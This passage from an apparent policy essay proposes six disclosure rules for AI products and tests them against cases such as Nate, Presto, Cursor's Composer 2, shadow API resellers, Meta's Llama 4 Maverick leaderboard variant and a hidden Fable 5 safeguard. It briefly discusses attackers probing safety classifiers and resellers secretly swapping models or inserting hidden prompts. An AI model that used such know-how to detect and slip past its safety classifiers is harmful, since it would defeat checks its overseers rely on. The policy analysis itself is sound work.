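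If Cursor was the provider, its duties covered only its own changes. It had to document them for regulators, give information to companies building on Composer 2, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the data it had added. The Commission's template for that summary includes a field for the name of any general-purpose model that the new one modifies, so the rule would have put Kimi's name in a public document. But the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking this rule until August 2026, more than four months after the launch.

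Cursor may have had further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter (a weight the model uses for a given token) for each token of data. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, and Moonshot reported training it on about 30 trillion tokens in all, which gives

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴

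Three times that is about 1.7 × 10²⁵, so Cursor's own training may have crossed the threshold, though not if this estimate is too high by a factor of two. If it did cross, Cursor had to notify the Commission within two weeks and assess the model's risks, unless it persuaded the Commission that the presumption was wrong. California's threshold is ten times higher and counts the base model's training too, but the total of about 2.3 × 10²⁵ is still less than a quarter of it.

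### Six rules

The existing duties leave gaps that six rules could fill:

1. A company that advertises a task as automated publishes its automation rate every quarter, using a fixed definition.
2. A company names the base model of any model it sells as its own, and every supplier whose software or staff handles customers' requests.
3. Every response carries a version identifier, which changes whenever the host changes the weights, their compression, the standing instructions or the filters. The company running the model signs the identifier.
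4. When a different model, a deliberately weakened version or a person produces an answer, the customer gets a notice with that answer saying what replaced the advertised system.
5. An executive signs a statement that links each published test score to a version identifier and lists every difference between the tested version and the one in use.
6. The company keeps records for five years of which version or staff account completed each task, along with its suppliers' bills, and opens them to inspectors.

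The automation rate needs the most careful definition, because Presto's misleading figure was defensible under the company's own definition. The rate should be the share of tasks that software completes without any person doing part of the work between the customer's request and the result. "Any person" should include contractors, suppliers' staff and the customer's own employees. A task is whatever the customer asked for, so an order counts once however many items it contains, and failed orders stay in the total. Checking a result before delivery counts as human help, even if the checker changes nothing, but labelling it afterwards to train the software does not. That distinction would settle much of the dispute over Amazon's Just Walk Out.

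The automation rate must also cover every site. If software completes 300 of 1,000 orders alone at pilot restaurants and none of the 9,000 orders at other restaurants, the company's rate is 300/10,000, or 3%, and it can't advertise the pilot's 30% as the rate for the whole product. A two-second confirmation lowers the rate as much as three minutes of typing, so the company should also publish the average human working time per task. A robotaxi company whose cars need human advice on half their trips would have an automation rate of 50%, but might need only 20 seconds of human work per trip.

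Naming the base model is the easiest of the six rules to follow. Cursor now names Kimi K2.5 on its page for Composer 2.5, which suggests it doesn't expect the disclosure to deter buyers. Once the EU's technical documentation duty applies, providers of high-risk systems will also have to document the outside models they use, but only for regulators.

Responses should include an identifier for the model that answered, because the name in a request may not determine which model is used. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that the model behind a general name can change and can depend on the customer's access. Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for AI systems in 2024, and a signature from the developer would make them harder to copy. The signature should cover the identifier and a hash of the request and answer. A reseller that swapped the model or inserted a hidden prompt could not then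 produce a valid developer signature for what the customer sent and received. Signatures don't stop a developer or host from lying about its own model; preventing that would take attestation or an inspection.

Anthropic and OpenAI already do some of what the fourth rule requires. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* promises a notice whenever Claude Opus 5 or 5.5 falls back to another model, and a label naming the model that answered. Customers pay that model's rate for its answer. They can turn switching off, in which case the conversation pauses. Through the API, Claude doesn't switch unless the customer has set up a fallback. OpenAI's Codex displays a notice when it reroutes a request, and OpenAI's API returns an error code when the company limits access over suspected hacking. An open refusal also satisfies the rule, because the customer doesn't mistake it for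 the advertised model's answer.

The signed statement that the tested system matches the product extends the written confirmation Arena now requires from companies entering its leaderboard. The EU will require signatures on test reports for high-risk systems, but a signed report proves only that someone ran the test, and the product may have changed since.

The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. That is too short for a case like Nate's, where about three years passed between the first alleged lies and the news report. California's law is a better model because it requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of their published safety documents for five years. Storing logs for that long would be cheap. A company with 10,000 orders a day would have about 18 million records after five years, and at 200 bytes each they would fit on a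 memory stick.

### Testing the rules against the cases

The table gives a judgment of what each rule would have done if a regulator had checked compliance and punished violations. "Sooner" means the rule would probably have exposed the problem earlier.

| Rule | Nate | Presto | Composer 2 | Shadow APIs | Fable 5 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation rate | Sooner | Prevented | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
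| Base model and suppliers | Sooner | Prevented | Prevented | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Version identifier | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Sooner | Sooner | Nothing |
| Notice of substitution | Nothing | Sooner | Nothing | Nothing | Prevented | Nothing |
| Signed match | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Prevented |
| Records | Sooner | Sooner | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

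Most of the cells in the table are "Nothing" because each rule targets one kind of false description. A regulator that required disclosure of only the automation rate would have done nothing about four of the six cases.

The rules work best against companies that relied on ambiguity or silence. Presto chose a definition that made its figure look good, and some of its executives objected to that definition. Presto would probably have reported the true rate if the law had fixed the definition, and naming its suppliers would have revealed Hi Auto's part in the product. Cursor called its omission a mistake and corrected it within a day. Meta had labelled Maverick's variant as experimental, so it would presumably have refused to sign a statement that the variant was the released model. It would then have had to describe the difference clearly or leave the score out.

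Users of Fable 5 could not tell which answers Anthropic had weakened. A notice would have solved this problem directly, while an identifier that changed with the safeguard would have helped only users who checked it.

Shadow APIs are the hardest case because a regulator can't easily inspect or fine an anonymous seller, and only one of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified had a valid corporate registration. The developer's signature is more promising, because the customer can check it without knowing who the reseller is. Eleven of the services run on open-source programs for reselling model access, mainly OneAPI and its derivative NewAPI, so if those two programs supported signatures, most resellers could easily pass them on. Many would still remove them, since the developer could use a signed answer to trace and close the account behind it. A customer would then know only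 that the answer was unverified. Conferences could help by requiring researchers to identify the endpoints they used, because most of the affected papers had passed peer review.

### When the company lies on the form

If Saniger lied to an investor about Nate's automation rate, as the SEC alleges, he might well have entered the same false figure on a government form. A disclosure rule would still have made the case easier to prove, because he would have signed a form that defined "success rate" and could not argue that the term meant something else. But someone would first have had to discover that the figure was false, so each rule needs a check that doesn't rely on the company's word.

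| Rule | How to catch a false disclosure |
|---|---|
| Automation rate | Trace a random sample of past orders through logs and contractors' bills |
| Base model and suppliers | Read the training records, contracts and invoices |
| Version identifier | Verify the developer's signature, or use attestation if the developer is the suspect |
| Notice of substitution | Compare the notices with the serving records |
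| Signed match | Send the evaluator's saved prompts to the public service |
| Records | Compare them with the records of payment and cloud companies |

Checks also need to be frequent. If a regulator inspects one company in ten each year, chosen at random, the chance that it inspects a particular company at least once in three years is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

Inspecting one in three each year would raise the chance of discovery to about 70%. Nate raised more than $42 million, so at a 27% chance of discovery, a fine would have to be about $155 million to cancel the expected benefit, even if every inspection detected the misrepresentation. No start-up could pay that, so the penalty also has to fall on whoever signs the disclosure. American law already does this for listed companies' financial reports. Chief executives must certify each report and can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one.

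The rules must also apply without the company's agreement. Under New York City's hiring law, employers decide for themselves whether their software falls within the definition, so a missing audit is weak evidence of a violation. Requiring companies to file an automation rate once they publicly advertise automation avoids this problem, because a regulator who sees the advertisement and finds no filing knows the company has broken the rule.

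### Objections

Companies will object that these rules expose trade secrets. The objection has some merit for supplier names, since a small company may have spent months finding a good supplier that a competitor could then approach. A regulator could let companies keep a supplier's name confidential if the supplier provides only routine services such as storage. But it should require them to name any supplier that does the advertised work, because confidentiality would hide the fact that the seller doesn't do that work itself. The other public disclosures reveal little that would help a competitor copy the product. A version identifier can be a meaningless string of characters, and an automation rate contains no code.

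Notices of substitution could also help attackers learn when a safety classifier has caught them. Willison reported that this was Anthropic's reason for hiding Fable's safeguard, and it is a real drawback. But the notice only has to name the model that answered, not quote the words that triggered the switch. Companies can also make probing more expensive. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic now charges customers for some kinds of request even when it blocks them before the model answers. It applies this to the categories with the fewest false alarms, so few honest users should pay for a blocked request. Opus 5.5 also has a visible fallback for requests about developing frontier language models, the topic on which Fable's safeguard was originally hidden, so Anthropic evidently considers the remaining risk acceptable.

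Another complaint is that nobody reads notices. This is true of most people, but a false public statement can fail if only a few check it. Suppose a product has 5,000 customers and each has a one in 1,000 chance of checking the disclosure carefully. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

Readers of Fable's system card found the hidden safeguard within hours, although most customers had surely never opened the card. Public disclosure works for a policy that affects everyone, but not for a model swap that affects one customer's requests. Machine-readable version identifiers help with such swaps, because a hospital's software could reject any answer from a version the hospital had not approved, without anyone reading a notice.

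Cost matters more for small companies, which can't spread lawyers' and auditors' fees over billions in revenue. In 2026 the EU extended some of its relief for small and medium-sized firms to slightly larger ones for a similar reason. But if small companies were completely exempt, the rules wouldn't cover Nate or nearly any of the shadow APIs, and a small company can raise a lot of money or handle very sensitive data. Lighter checks would be better. Tracing 400 orders at five minutes each takes about 33 hours, or $3,300 at $100 an hour, which is trivial for a company that has raised millions. A founder with 50 customers could publish the rate, keep the records, and be audited only if someone complains.

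Frequent updates are the hardest practical problem. Cursor trains Composer on real users' interactions and releases improved checkpoints several times a day. At three releases a day, a quarterly safety test would be about 270 versions out of date by the next test. Software can assign each version a new identifier automatically, but nobody can repeat a full evaluation every eight hours.

The signed statement therefore has to allow for change. It could identify the last version that had a full test and give the number of updates since then, along with results from a short daily test. A large shift in those results would require a new evaluation. The AI Act treats high-risk systems similarly. The provider can describe planned changes in its original assessment, and an unplanned change that affects compliance counts as a "substantial modification". Such a statement is weaker than testing every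 version, but customers would at least know how much the product had changed since the published tests.

### Public disclosure or a confidential file

Regulators could instead ask for this information in confidence. A confidential filing can contain far more than a public one, including order logs, suppliers' prices and the details of a safety classifier. The regulator can also compare filings from different companies. If the company behind a shopping app reports no human workers and a call centre lists that company as its largest client, the regulator could spot the contradiction even though neither company's customers could.

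Disclosure only to a regulator is weak because the regulator may not examine what it could see. In Europe, officials receive documentation on general-purpose models only when they ask for it, and New York City's enforcement of its hiring law shows how little a busy agency may do. Public disclosures have many more potential readers, including competitors, journalists and short sellers with money at stake. The known cases support public disclosure, since the quick discoveries about Composer 2 and Fable 5 came from evidence that outsiders could reach.

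Disclosure rules should require companies to publish their claims but let them keep the supporting records confidential. Customers and investors rely on the automation rate, the base model, the identifiers, the notices and the signed match, so these should be public. They don't need shoppers' addresses or the classifier's triggers. California's law is a useful precedent because it lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from their published safety documents but generally requires them to describe and justify what they removed. A regulator could add the missing check by inspecting a random sample of the confidential records each year, without waiting for a complaint.
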